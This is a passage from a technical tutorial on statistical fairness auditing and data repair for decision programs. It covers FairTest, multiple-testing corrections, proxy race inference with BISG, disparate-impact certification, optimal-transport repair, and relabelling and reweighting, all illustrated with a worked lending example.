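The formula above is unreliable for small groups. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use it only when the subgroup and everyone else each have at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions. For smaller groups they use a Bayesian method. They start from a flat prior, which favours no particular approval rates, and update it with the recorded decisions. They then draw many plausible pairs of approval rates, calculate the gap between the two rates in each pair, and take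 the range that holds the middle 95% of the gaps. For the 20 older applicants this range is roughly −2 to 39 points, so the conclusion is the same.

Ferrara and colleagues also work out when a group is too small to test. If a program refuses half of all applicants, a subgroup of 10 needs at least 9 refusals to show a significant disadvantage. If it refuses 90%, the subgroup needs at least 35 members, even if the program refuses all of them. A fixed threshold doesn't account for these limits. When Ferrara's team split the COMPAS records at random 20 times, a 10-point threshold flagged one small group in about half of the splits, while their test never flagged it. In census data, the threshold missed a smaller but significant gap affecting a large group.

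A non-significant result for a tiny group is not evidence of fairness. *KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and reports the smallest difference detectable with the available data.

### How FairTest finds subgroups

An auditor who does not know which subgroups to examine can search for them with the tool introduced in *FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2017). The user sorts the columns of the record into protected attributes, contextual attributes that can divide people into subgroups (such as state or occupation), and explanatory attributes that may legitimately affect the result.

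FairTest then measures the association between the protected attribute and the output. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the measure can be the difference in selection rates. If the attribute or the output has several categories, FairTest uses mutual information, which is zero when knowing a person's group doesn't help predict the output. It uses correlation for numerical quantities such as age and prediction error. When a program can assign many different labels, FairTest uses regression to find the labels most strongly associated with each group.

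FairTest searches a random half of the records. It tries dividing the population by each contextual attribute and keeps the division whose parts have the strongest average association. It then repeats this within each part, which produces a decision tree. It keeps a division only if at least one part has a stronger association than the undivided group. By default, it stops dividing after five levels or when a part has fewer than 100 people.

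Because the search selects subgroups for their large gaps, some of those gaps will be flukes. FairTest measures them again on the other half of the records, which the search did not use. It must still correct for the number of tests. If an auditor independently tests 20 subgroups that are treated fairly, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

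FairTest uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which keeps that chance below 5%. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if none really exists. Suppose five subgroups have p-values of 0.004, 0.013, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20. The smallest is below 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01, so that subgroup is flagged. The next is above 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125, so the procedure stops and flags no others. Without a correction, four would count as significant. Testing only the pair of groups with the largest gap would not avoid the problem, because the auditor has picked that pair for being extreme.

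Tramèr and colleagues tried FairTest on a simulation of a pricing scheme once used by Staples, an office retailer, which gave discounts to customers who lived near a competitor's store. Across the United States, 6% of both lower-income and higher-income customers paid the high price. Among white Californians, 8% of those with lower incomes paid it, compared with 4% of the rest. FairTest found 224 candidate subgroups, of which 100 were significant. It reported 21, because it leaves out any subgroup whose gap is no larger than that of a broader group containing it.

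In another test, Tramèr and colleagues planted ten biased subgroups among about a million synthetic users. FairTest raised no false alarms, but it often missed weak effects in small subgroups.

### Controlling for explanations

Explanatory attributes can change the result. FairTest used half of the records of 1973 graduate admissions at Berkeley for testing. Among the 2,213 applicants in that half, the university had admitted 32% of the women and 48% of the men. When Tramèr and colleagues made department an explanatory attribute, FairTest compared women and men who had applied to the same department, and the average difference was no longer significant. The only department with a significant gap had admitted 85% of women and 63% of men. Far more men than women had applied to the two departments that admitted about 65% of their applicants, which raised the men's overall rate.

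The same control can hide discrimination. A lender that declares postcode an explanatory attribute will compare only people in the same postcode, so the results will not show the effect of refusing whole neighbourhoods. FairTest leaves this choice to the user, as Themis does.

Trying one explanation after another also raises the risk of false findings, because the user chooses each new test after seeing the last result. FairTest therefore has the user enter the number of rounds they plan and reserves separate test data for each, which makes the sample in every round smaller.

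### A health predictor and an image tagger

Tramèr and colleagues used FairTest on a program that predicts how many times a patient will visit a hospital in the next year. They built the program with a winning method from a public competition and tested it on data from 86,359 people. The average error was 0.42 on the predictions' logarithmic scale. Errors grew with age (correlation 0.21 to 0.24), and the correlation was strongest among patients who had previously needed urgent care (0.27 to 0.35). In that subgroup, the average error was 1.07 for patients aged 61 to 99 and 0.33 for younger patients.

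They suspected that older patients' visits were harder to predict. To check, they trained several models on random subsets of the data and used the spread of the predictions to measure confidence. The correlation between age and error fell to between 0.04 and 0.09 among the half of patients with the more confident predictions, compared with 0.17 to 0.23 in the other half. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that an insurer could use the program to adjust premiums only when its predictions are confident, and then run FairTest again on the new premiums. The second run matters because the rule would probably exclude more older patients than younger ones.

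A correlation between age and the size of the error does not show whether the program predicts too few visits for older patients or just predicts their visits less precisely. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) presents a newer tree method that separates systematic error from variability and handles continuous attributes such as age without dividing them into bands.

The image tagger was a ready-made program that attached five labels to each photograph. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on 1,405 photographs of Black people and 1,243 of white people. In the half used for testing, it attached the label "cattle" to 2% of the photographs of Black people and almost none of those of white people, although none of the images with that label showed farm animals. It attached the label "person" to 96% of the photographs of Black people and 99% of those of white people, so it omitted this label about four times as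 often for Black people. The confidence interval for the three-point difference runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points, so the disparity is statistically significant but its size is uncertain.

### Combinations of attributes

A program can look fair by sex and by race yet refuse everyone with a particular combination of the two. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a program that approves only Black men and white women. With 100 people in each combination, the approvals are:

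| | Men | Women | Approval rate by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| White | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Approval rate by sex | 50% | 50% | |

FairTest would detect this if the user made sex the protected attribute and race a contextual one, because dividing people by race reveals the gap between men and women. But suppose the pattern also reverses with age, so that the program approves young Black men and old Black women. Dividing by race alone or by age alone then shows no gap between the sexes, so the tree stops before it divides by both.

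Checking every combination becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. In the method Kearns and colleagues propose, an auditor instead trains a model to predict the program's decisions from protected attributes alone. If the model can identify people whom the program refuses unusually often, those people form a subgroup that fares worse. They proved that this search is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods often succeed. They used regression to audit groups defined by 18 attributes in a dataset on communities and crime. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) reports that auditing very large families of groups remains hard, while researchers have made much progress on lists of groups short enough to check one by one.

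Their measure multiplies a subgroup's gap by its share of the population, which keeps tiny groups from dominating the search but can also hide serious harm to them. A 40-point gap for 1% of people scores 0.004, less than the 0.005 for a one-point gap for half the population.

Gitiaux and Rangwala (2019), in *Multi-Differential Fairness Auditor for Black Box Classifiers*, reweight the data so that the groups they compare have similar characteristics, then look for the worst-treated subgroup. In records from Broward County, they found that African-American defendants with little criminal history were three times as likely as similar defendants of other races to receive a high-risk rating for violent reoffending. They also found discrimination against smaller subgroups in programs that other methods had already corrected for overall group differences.

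An auditor testing many groups may accept a few false alarms to find more real gaps. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) tested 58 overlapping groups defined by race, sex and age in COMPAS records of 6,781 people. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of flags that were false to 10%. Mistakes do more harm when certifying that groups are treated acceptably, so for that task they use stricter bounds that hold for all groups at once. They calculate these bounds with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the records to estimate how much the results vary.

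*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) limits the share of false flags with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th smallest of m with k/m times the chosen limit, and flags every group up to the last one that passes. With a limit of 5%, the thresholds for the five p-values above are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first four pass, so the procedure flags four groups, whereas Holm–Bonferroni flagged only one. As *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out, the false-flag rate equals the chance of flagging any group when no group actually fares worse, because every flag is then false.

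### When nobody recorded group membership

All of these methods need to know who belongs to which group, and many records omit it. American lenders, for instance, generally may not collect applicants' race for loans other than mortgages. Auditors often infer it from names and addresses instead. The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Let a₁ be the share of people with a given surname who belong to racial group 1, and b₁ the share of that group's whole population who live in a given area, and likewise for the other groups. The chance that a resident with that surname belongs to group 1 is then

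$$\frac{a_1 b_1}{a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + \dots}.$$

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and an area contains 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population. A resident with that surname then has a 75% chance of being Black (0.5 × 0.03 ÷ (0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.01)). The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), which describes a working system built on BISG, acknowledges the assumption is probably untrue. Relatives who share a surname often live near one another.

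In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) used data on 1,851,858 North Carolina voters who had stated their race to test a version that also uses first names. When they assigned each voter to the most likely group, 81% of the labels were right. Of the voters labelled Black, 74% had described themselves as Black. But the method labelled only 65% of all Black voters as Black, and 32% as white.

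Such errors usually shrink a gap if they are unrelated to the decisions. Suppose the lender infers membership and mislabels 100 people from each of its two groups. The 400 people labelled B now include 300 from group B and 100 from group A, so their approval rate is 45%. The rate for those labelled A falls to 56.7%. The gap drops from 20 points to 11.7, and the ratio of selection rates rises from 67% to 79%, just below the 80% rule's threshold. A larger sample would narrow the interval around the estimate without correcting this error.

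Errors in inferred race are often related to the outcome, which can make the measured gap larger than the true one. According to *STRATA* (2025), BISG often labels members of minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white. If lenders approve these people more often than others in their group, leaving them out makes the group's approval rate look lower than it is. Xin and colleagues found an inflated gap when they matched the voters to car insurance prices. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 higher than white voters' by stated race, but $3.42 higher by inferred race. Mislabelling unrelated to price would have reduced the gap to $1.71. Their data are especially prone to this problem because the premiums vary only by ZIP code, age and gender, and the race inference also uses ZIP code.

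An auditor can give an applicant with a 75% probability of being Black a weight of 0.75 in the Black group, rather than assigning each person to a single group. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) show in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that the resulting estimate of the gap between groups is still biased if race and the outcome are related among people with the same surname and address. If a lender approves white applicants more often than Black applicants who share their surname and neighbourhood, the estimate will understate the gap.

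A correction called BIRDiE instead assumes that a person's name is unrelated to the outcome once race and location are known. This assumption is often more plausible, according to *ℓBISG* (2026), but it fails if an employer reacts to the name itself. Census tables give no useful information about people with uncommon names, so *ℓBISG* estimates their race from lists of names associated with each group.

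Other researchers calculate the full range of gaps compatible with the names and addresses. This reflects the uncertainty better, but the range may be too wide to settle a dispute. Xin and colleagues recommend treating audits based on inferred race as a diagnostic tool rather than a definitive measure of discrimination. They also point to an arrangement in which a trusted third party holds people's stated race and makes the comparison, so the insurer never sees that information.

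## Check a dataset for hidden group information and repair its values

A lender can look for group bias before it makes any decisions by checking whether the data it plans to use reveal who belongs to which group. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) describes such a check and a way to repair data that fail it. An auditor hides the race column and trains a model to predict race from the remaining attributes, because a program without that column can treat the races differently only through proxies. If even the best possible model does no better than chance, no program that uses only those attributes can breach the 80% rule.

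The auditor has to know each person's race but does not need the lender's program. The result also applies to future programs that use only the attributes in the file.

### How good a guess is too good?

Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of these guesses. If 90% of applicants belong to group A, a model that always answers "A" is right 90% of the time even though it has learned nothing. Feldman and colleagues instead use the balanced error rate (BER), which is the average of the two groups' error rates. The model that always answers "A" has an error rate of 0 in group A and 1 in group B, so its BER is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. A perfect model has a BER of 0.

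To connect this measure with the 80% rule, suppose a program approves a share β of protected group B and a share π of group A. Someone who sees only the decisions could guess that every approved applicant belongs to A and every refused one to B. The guess is wrong for the share β of group B that the program approved and the share 1 − π of group A that it refused, so

$$BER = \frac{\beta+(1-\pi)}{2}.$$

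A breach of the 80% rule means that β is less than 0.8π, so π is more than 1.25β. Putting 1.25β in place of π gives

$$BER < \frac{1+\beta-1.25\beta}{2} = \frac{1}{2}-\frac{\beta}{8}.$$

Every breach therefore allows someone to guess people's groups with a balanced error rate below 1/2 − β/8. Because the program works out its decisions from the applicants' attributes, a good enough model could make the same guesses from those attributes. If the best possible model stays above the threshold, no program that approves a share β of group B can be in breach. The argument also works in reverse. Anyone with a model that beats the threshold could turn it into a program that breaches the rule, by approving everyone the model places in group A. (β is then the share of group B that the model wrongly places in A.)

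In the lending example, β is 0.40, so the threshold is 0.45. Guessing an applicant's group from the decision alone is wrong for 40% of each group (240 of the 600 applicants in group A and 160 of the 400 in group B). The balanced error rate is therefore 0.40, which is below the threshold, so the check detects the breach. The margin of error is about 0.03, half the margin for the gap in selection rates, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

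A pass is harder to interpret, because the threshold depends on β and a future program may approve fewer people. Suppose the best possible guess has a balanced error rate of 0.46. Selection rates can then differ by at most 1 − 2 × 0.46, or 8 percentage points. A program that approves 40% of group B can approve at most 48% of group A, which satisfies the rule. But a stricter lender could approve 10% of group B and 18% of group A, a ratio of only 56%, which violates it. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee weakens as β falls, and they recommend using the lowest plausible value when β is uncertain.

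### Why a failed guess proves little

The guarantee requires the best possible guess of each person's group, but an auditor sees only the guesses of particular models. Suppose a file records two coin flips for each person, which always agree in group A and always differ in group B. Each coin comes up heads half the time in both groups, so neither coin alone reveals anything about a person's group, but the two together always identify it.

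Logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each attribute, so it would give both coins a weight of zero and predict group membership no better than chance. An auditor who used only logistic regression would pass the file, and a lender could then approve everyone whose coins agree, which is all of group A and none of group B. Feldman and colleagues run their check with a linear support vector machine, which separates the groups with a flat boundary and would fail on the coins for the same reason.

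The problem also affects methods that train a model against an adversary, a second model that tries to guess people's groups from the first one's scores. *OT-FairBoost* (2026) notes that the resulting fairness is limited by the adversary's ability to detect a link between scores and groups. An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate how much group information the data contains. In a file with fifty columns, almost every record is unique, so a flexible model may memorise which group each record belongs to. The auditor therefore has to measure the model's errors on records it was not trained on.

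del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, give an exact formula for the best possible guess. The lowest achievable balanced error rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-d),$$

where d is the total variation distance between the groups. To find d, take any set of attribute values, compare the shares of the two groups that fall within it, and look for the set with the largest difference. For the coins, the set "both agree" contains all of group A and none of group B, so d is 1 and the best error rate is 0. The formula does not make the auditor's job much easier, because d is hard to compute and the auditor may overlook the set with the largest difference.

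Feldman and colleagues tested the check on three datasets, both unrepaired and repaired to different degrees. They compared the balanced error rate with the ratio of selection rates from three kinds of classifier. Only a few cases passed the check and still led to a breach. All were very close to the threshold, and error in the estimate of β probably explains them. This is encouraging, but all three classifiers add up separate contributions from each attribute, so none would have used a pattern like the coin flips.

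### Replace each value with one of equal rank

Deleting the attribute that reveals the most about group membership can increase discrimination. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) gives an invented example in which two attributes together reveal the group. Retraining the model without one of them raised the measured discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%.

Feldman and colleagues keep the attribute and change its values. They find each person's rank within their own group, look up the value at that rank in every group, and give the person the median of those values. In symbols, a value y in group x becomes

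$$\bar{y} = F_A^{-1}(F_x(y)),$$

where F_x(y) is the person's rank and F_A⁻¹(u) is the median of the groups' values at rank u. With two groups, the median is the point halfway between the two values. After the repair every group has the same distribution, called the median distribution, so the attribute on its own no longer carries any information about group membership.

Their illustration uses invented scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repaired scores average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. (The paper puts them at the 95th percentile, but two standard deviations up is nearly the 98th.)

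The repair preserves people's rank within each group, so a university could still pick out the strongest women and the strongest men. However, it can change the order between groups. For example, one woman's score drops from 600 to 512.5, while one man's rises from 480 to 595. This corrects an error if the test understates men's ability, but if the men really are less well prepared, it hides a fact that the university may have good reason to consider.

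The groups used for ranking can differ from the protected groups. Feldman and colleagues compare their method with a Texas rule that admits the top 10% of every high school class to the University of Texas. The rule ranks students within their school, and the school a student attends is correlated with race.

They also prove that the median distribution is the common target that requires the least movement, measured by earthmover distance. For a single attribute, this is the average distance between values of equal rank. The repair leaves the recorded outcomes unchanged, unlike methods that correct labels or weights.

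If a full repair worked perfectly in the lending example, the lender would approve the same share of both groups. Still making 520 loans, it would approve 52% of each group, or 312 people in group A and 208 in group B. The ratio of selection rates would rise from 67% to 100%. But at least 8 of group B's loans would go to people who will not repay, and the lender would refuse at least 108 qualified people in group A, up from 84. Because the base rates differ, equalized odds would also fail unless the decisions were independent of qualification.

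### Partial repair

A lender that cannot afford to lose so much information can move each value only part of the way:

$$\text{new value} = (1-\lambda)\times\text{original} + \lambda\times\text{fully repaired}.$$

With λ = 0.5, the woman's 750 becomes 687.5 and the man's 500 becomes 562.5, so the gap between them falls from 250 points to 125. Feldman and colleagues call this geometric repair. They also describe a combinatorial version, which chooses among the values the groups already have at each rank. It can reverse the order of two people in the same group, but it performed about as well as geometric repair in their experiments.

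Moving values most of the way toward a common distribution can still leave the groups easy to tell apart. In an example from del Barrio and colleagues, group A's values are spread evenly between 2 and 3, and group B's between −3 and −2. An 80% geometric repair moves group A to between 0 and 1 and group B to between −1 and 0. The groups are much closer, but the sign of a value still shows which group it came from.

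An alternative, random repair, fully repairs each person's record with probability λ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With λ = 0.8, no program can produce a gap in selection rates of more than 20 percentage points, and the balanced error rate cannot fall below 0.40. However, two people with identical records may receive different values by chance.

del Barrio and colleagues compared the two methods on Adult Income, a standard dataset for predicting high incomes from US census records. With logistic regression, reaching a ratio of 0.8 between women's and men's selection rates took a 30% random repair or a 55% geometric one. The error rates were 20.7% and 21.4%, against 20.6% with no repair. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, both methods needed a 50% repair, and the errors were 19.3% for random repair and 20.8% for geometric repair, up from 16.8%.

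### What the repair costs in accuracy

Feldman and colleagues measured the downside of their repair on Adult Income, German Credit and a set of exam results. German Credit classifies 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks, and they compared people on either side of age 25. The exam results come from 118 firefighters who took the promotion exam at issue in the US Supreme Court case Ricci v. DeStefano. All three datasets violated the 80% rule before the repair and met it afterward.

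Feldman and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the balanced error rate in predicting the recorded outcome, so 50% is no better than guessing. Full repair lowered accuracy only from about 74% to 72% on Adult Income, but from about 72% to 50% on German Credit. They suspect that the difference lies in the data, since other correction methods caused a similar decline on German Credit. A lender can't assume that a repair that barely reduces accuracy on one dataset will do the same on another.

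The firefighters' data illustrate a problem with the measure. The dataset doesn't record who was fit for promotion, so Feldman and colleagues treated a combined exam score of at least 70% as the correct answer. By that standard the unrepaired scores are perfect, and every decision the repair changes counts as an error, even if the exam was biased. Feldman and colleagues point out that lower accuracy may be desirable if a model was accurate because it reproduced past discrimination.

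They also repaired Adult Income for gender and race together. Accuracy fell about as much as it did in the worse of the two separate repairs, perhaps because the dataset is large enough to have many people in each combination of gender and race. But their fairness figure is the average of three ratios, which compare white women, non-white men and non-white women with white men, so the average could pass the 80% threshold while one of these groups remained below it.

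On both the German Credit and Adult Income datasets, the repair allowed higher accuracy than three earlier methods at any given level of fairness. Some of this advantage may have come from the classifiers, which Feldman and colleagues set to give both outcomes equal weight. Even on unrepaired data, their logistic regression was fairer and more accurate than the one in the earlier comparison.

The method needs attributes with a natural order. Feldman and colleagues deleted unordered categories before applying it, so a lender would have to delete its postcode column or replace it with a number, such as the average local house price. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested a version of the repair on synthetic records generated to protect people's privacy. The repair did little to correct the bias, and the study attributes this to data that did not meet the method's assumptions.

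### Combinations of attributes

The method's most serious gap is that it repairs attributes one at a time. Feldman and colleagues' proof that the repaired data are fair applies to a single attribute. In the coin example, each coin already has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair changes nothing and the two coins together still reveal everyone's group.

To close this gap, del Barrio and colleagues repair whole records. They use optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little total movement as possible. It pairs members of the two groups so that the total squared distance between paired records is as small as possible. The repair then moves both members of each pair to the same point between them.

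In the coin example, heads is 1 and tails is 0. Group A contains the records (1, 1) and (0, 0), and group B contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). One of the pairings with the smallest total distance matches (1, 1) with (1, 0), and (0, 0) with (0, 1). Moving both records in each pair to their midpoint leaves each group with (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), so nobody can tell the groups apart. But the second coin is now 0.5 for everyone, so any useful information it carried is gone.

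The resulting shared distribution is called a Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average of the groups' distributions. For a single attribute and two equally weighted groups, it is the same as Feldman and colleagues' median distribution. Del Barrio and colleagues also prove that if the chance of the outcome changes smoothly with the attributes, repair increases the best classifier's error by at most a constant times the typical distance that records move. The barycenter keeps that distance small, which is a reason to choose it.

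Groups of different sizes complicate the pairing. In the lending example, each of the 400 people in group B must be matched with one and a half people in group A. del Barrio and colleagues tried averaging each person's matches into a single record, which leaves the groups slightly different, and splitting each person into several weighted records, which makes the groups identical. They trained two classifiers on unrepaired Adult Income data and then repaired five numerical attributes of the people in the test sample:

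| Repair of the test records | Logistic regression: error | Women's selection rate ÷ men's | Random forest: error | Women's selection rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 0.50 | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| Each attribute separately | 21.3% | 0.94 | 21.5% | 1.09 |
| Whole records, averaged | 21.8% | 0.94 | 22.7% | 1.10 |
| Whole records, split | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% | 1.00 |

Splitting guaranteed the ratios of 1.00 by making the men's and women's test records identical. Repairing each attribute separately also brought the ratios close to 1, and their confidence intervals include 1. Combinations of these five attributes therefore seem to have had little effect on the two classifiers. The clearer benefit of splitting whole records was a lower error rate.

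### Recent work on whole-record repair

Finding the best pairing becomes slow for large datasets. Montesuma, Bendou and Gartrell (2025), in *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation*, calculate the barycenter from small random batches of records, which made the calculation 2 to 50 times as fast as with methods that need all the records at once. Montesuma (2026), in *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching*, trains a neural network, BaryFM, that moves records gradually from each group's distribution to the barycenter. He then trained logistic regression on the repaired data:

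| Dataset | Groups compared | Ratio of selection rates, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Gender | 0.51 → 1.01 | 80.8% → 79.7% |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.66 → 1.02 | 69.2% → 67.6% |
| Credit default | Gender | 0.97 → 0.99 | 80.8% → 80.8% |
| US survey of incomes | Gender and race | 0.84 → 1.00 | 83.7% → 82.4% |

Equalizing selection rates lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on every dataset. The reported ratios are averages, though, and on Adult Income the standard deviation was 0.17, so a single repair could end up well short of equality. The results also depended heavily on the method. Of the other neural networks Montesuma tested on Adult Income, one raised the ratio only to 0.65 and another lowered it to 0.36, which is worse than no repair.

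Logistic regression is also a weak test of a repair that is supposed to remove information from combinations of attributes, because it would have missed the pattern in the coin flips even in unrepaired data. A stronger test would be to train a more flexible model to predict people's groups from the repaired records.

The pairing covers only people already in the file, so it provides no repaired values for new applicants. A lender could repeat the whole calculation for each application, but this would be slow and could change the repaired values of earlier applicants. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo, 2025) extends the existing repair to new records. Its method divides the possible records into regions, links each region to the repaired version of a known record, and smooths out the jumps at the boundaries.

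The extended repair has a property called cyclical monotonicity, which generalizes rank preservation to several attributes. Exchanging repaired values among any set of people would never reduce the total squared distance between their original and repaired values. The method assumes that new applicants resemble earlier ones, so a lender entering a new market would have to recalculate the repair.

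Small groups are a problem for data repair, as they are for auditing. Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport*, note that data from underrepresented subgroups give a poor estimate of how to change their records. They use a statistical stopping rule to decide when they have learned enough about each subgroup for the repair.

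Many lenders also don't know which group each applicant belongs to. *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023) describes a repair that uses information about how attributes are distributed in the wider population instead of each person's group membership. The repair handles only one protected attribute with two groups.

Full repair removes every difference between groups, including any that a lender could justify. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) removes only the differences that remain between groups among people who share some other characteristic. It learns the repair from a small research sample and applies it to archived records. If that characteristic were education, the repair would equalise incomes between men and women with the same schooling but keep income differences that schooling explains. Someone still has to decide which characteristics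 count as a justification, as with FairTest's explanatory attributes.

Another way to preserve information is to design the repair for a particular prediction. A lender that wants to predict repayment may not need to equalise attributes unrelated to repayment. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) takes this approach, but notes that researchers have not established when data repaired for one model will remain effective for another. By contrast, if every group has exactly the same distribution of whole records, any program that uses only those records is guaranteed to select from each group at the same rate.

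## Correct training labels and weights with as few changes as possible

Repairing attribute values leaves any biased labels in the data. Other methods change the labels, or how much each record counts in training. Every change moves the data further from what happened, so these methods are designed to change as little as possible, though they differ in how they measure the amount of change.

### What counts as a small change

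In the lending example, the training labels are past approvals. The lender approved 360 of 600 people in group A and 160 of 400 in group B, and it wants the approval rates in the training data to be equal before it trains a model.

Marking 80 refused applicants in group B as approved brings both groups to a 60% approval rate with the fewest label changes. The file then contains 600 approvals instead of 520, and a model trained on it may approve more loans than the lender can fund. If the total has to stay at 520, the lender must change at least 96 labels, turning 48 refusals in group B into approvals and 48 approvals in group A into refusals. Both groups then have a 52% approval rate.

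The lender could instead look for the smallest total shift in the data, measured by comparing the whole file before and after the repair without the group column. Suppose a refused applicant in group B and an approved one in group A have the same income, savings and loan amount. If the lender swaps their labels, the file without its group column contains the same records as before. With 48 such pairs, the lender could equalise the groups with no total shift.

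Another way to repair the labels is to cap the change to any one person's record. If each label may change with a probability of at most 10%, the lender can promote about 24 of the 240 people refused in group B and demote about 36 of the 360 approved in group A. The approval rates become 46% in group B and 54% in group A, which is as close as the cap allows. Equal rates with 520 approvals require a cap of at least 20%. At exactly 20%, everyone refused in group B has the same one-in-five chance of promotion, whereas a lender that limits only the number of changed labels can promote 48 of them and leave the other 192 refused.

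### Relabel the borderline cases

Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a relabelling method that keeps the total number of approvals fixed, on the grounds that banks and universities usually have a limited number of loans or places to give out. Each promotion raises group B's approval rate by 1/400, and each demotion lowers group A's by 1/600. One of each closes the gap by 1/240, so the number of pairs needed is

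$$M = \text{gap}\times\frac{n_A\,n_B}{n_A+n_B} = 0.20\times\frac{600\times 400}{1000} = 48.$$

To choose whose labels to change, the lender trains a model on the original labels and uses it to score everyone's chance of approval. It then relabels the 48 highest-scoring people refused in group B as approved, and the 48 lowest-scoring people approved in group A as refused. In a worked example by Kamiran and Calders, an employer accepts four of five men and two of five women, so changing one label in each group makes the acceptance rates equal. The rejected women have scores of 40%, 2% and 2%, and the accepted men 69%, 89%, 98% and 98%. The method relabels the woman at 40% as accepted and the man at 69% as rejected.

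Changing the labels of borderline cases is meant to correct the decisions that bias most likely affected, with the least loss of accuracy. But the scores used to find these cases come from a model trained on the labels suspected of bias. If loan officers refused nearly everyone from one neighbourhood, its residents will get low scores, and the people the bias hurt most will be too far from the borderline to have their refusals relabelled as approvals.

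### Reweight the records

Reweighting gives each record a weight without changing the record itself. The weight is the share of records that would have the same group and label if group and label were unrelated, divided by the share that actually do. For approved applicants in group B, the expected share is 0.40 × 0.52 = 0.208 and the actual share is 0.16, so the weight is 1.3.

| | Records | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted total |
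|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 360 | 0.312 | 0.36 | 0.867 | 312 |
| A, refused | 240 | 0.288 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 288 |
| B, approved | 160 | 0.208 | 0.16 | 1.3 | 208 |
| B, refused | 240 | 0.192 | 0.24 | 0.8 | 192 |

The weighted totals give both groups an approval rate of 52%, as relabelling did. If a training program cannot use weights, the lender can instead duplicate 48 approvals in group B and 48 refusals in group A, and drop 48 refusals in B and 48 approvals in A. It can choose these records at random or choose the borderline ones, which is called preferential sampling.

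Kamiran and Calders tested the methods on US census records of 48,842 people. The share with high incomes was 19.45 percentage points higher among men than among women. By the formula above, relabelling the whole file would take about 2,100 changes in each group. They repaired only the training data and measured the results on unmodified records. With preferential sampling, the gap in a decision tree's predictions fell from 16.5 points to 3.3, and its accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Removing the sex column alone left a gap of 16.7 points.

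Relabelling and preferential sampling generally gave a better balance of accuracy and equality than reweighting. This is probably because reweighting affects everyone in a category, including people any model would approve, while the other two methods focus on borderline cases, where a model's decisions can change.

Equal rates in the training data don't guarantee equal rates in the predictions, and the remaining gap depends partly on the model. Kamiran and Calders trained models that label each person by a vote among the most similar people in the data. As they increased the number of voters from 1 to 19, accuracy rose, but so did the gap between the predicted rates for men and women. A model that is less sensitive to noise in its training data is also less sensitive to the corrections, since a few changed labels look like noise.

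Users of ready-made versions may not learn what the method is meant to achieve. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) checked the online documentation of several well-known fairness toolkits. For the AIF360 toolkit's version of reweighting, they could not find which definition of fairness it is meant to satisfy or whether it guarantees anything. The weights above are meant to equalize selection rates, so a lender that wants equal opportunity would need a different correction.

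### Limit the change to each person's record

Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, combine a small total shift with a cap on individual changes. Their method may alter both a person's attributes x and label y, and it does so at random, with probabilities that depend on x, y and the person's group d. It chooses the probabilities that minimise

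$$\Delta(\text{repaired data},\ \text{original data})$$

while satisfying two conditions:

$$\left|\frac{P(\hat y\mid d_1)}{P(\hat y\mid d_2)}-1\right|\le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad E\left[\delta\mid d,x,y\right]\le c.$$

Here Δ measures the total shift, ignoring group membership, and ŷ is the repaired label. The condition on the left limits discrimination by keeping the rate of each outcome nearly equal in any two groups. In the lending example, 0.60 ÷ 0.40 − 1 = 0.5, so any ε below 0.5 requires a repair. The condition on the right limits distortion. The user assigns a penalty δ to every possible change, and the average penalty for people with a given record must not exceed c.

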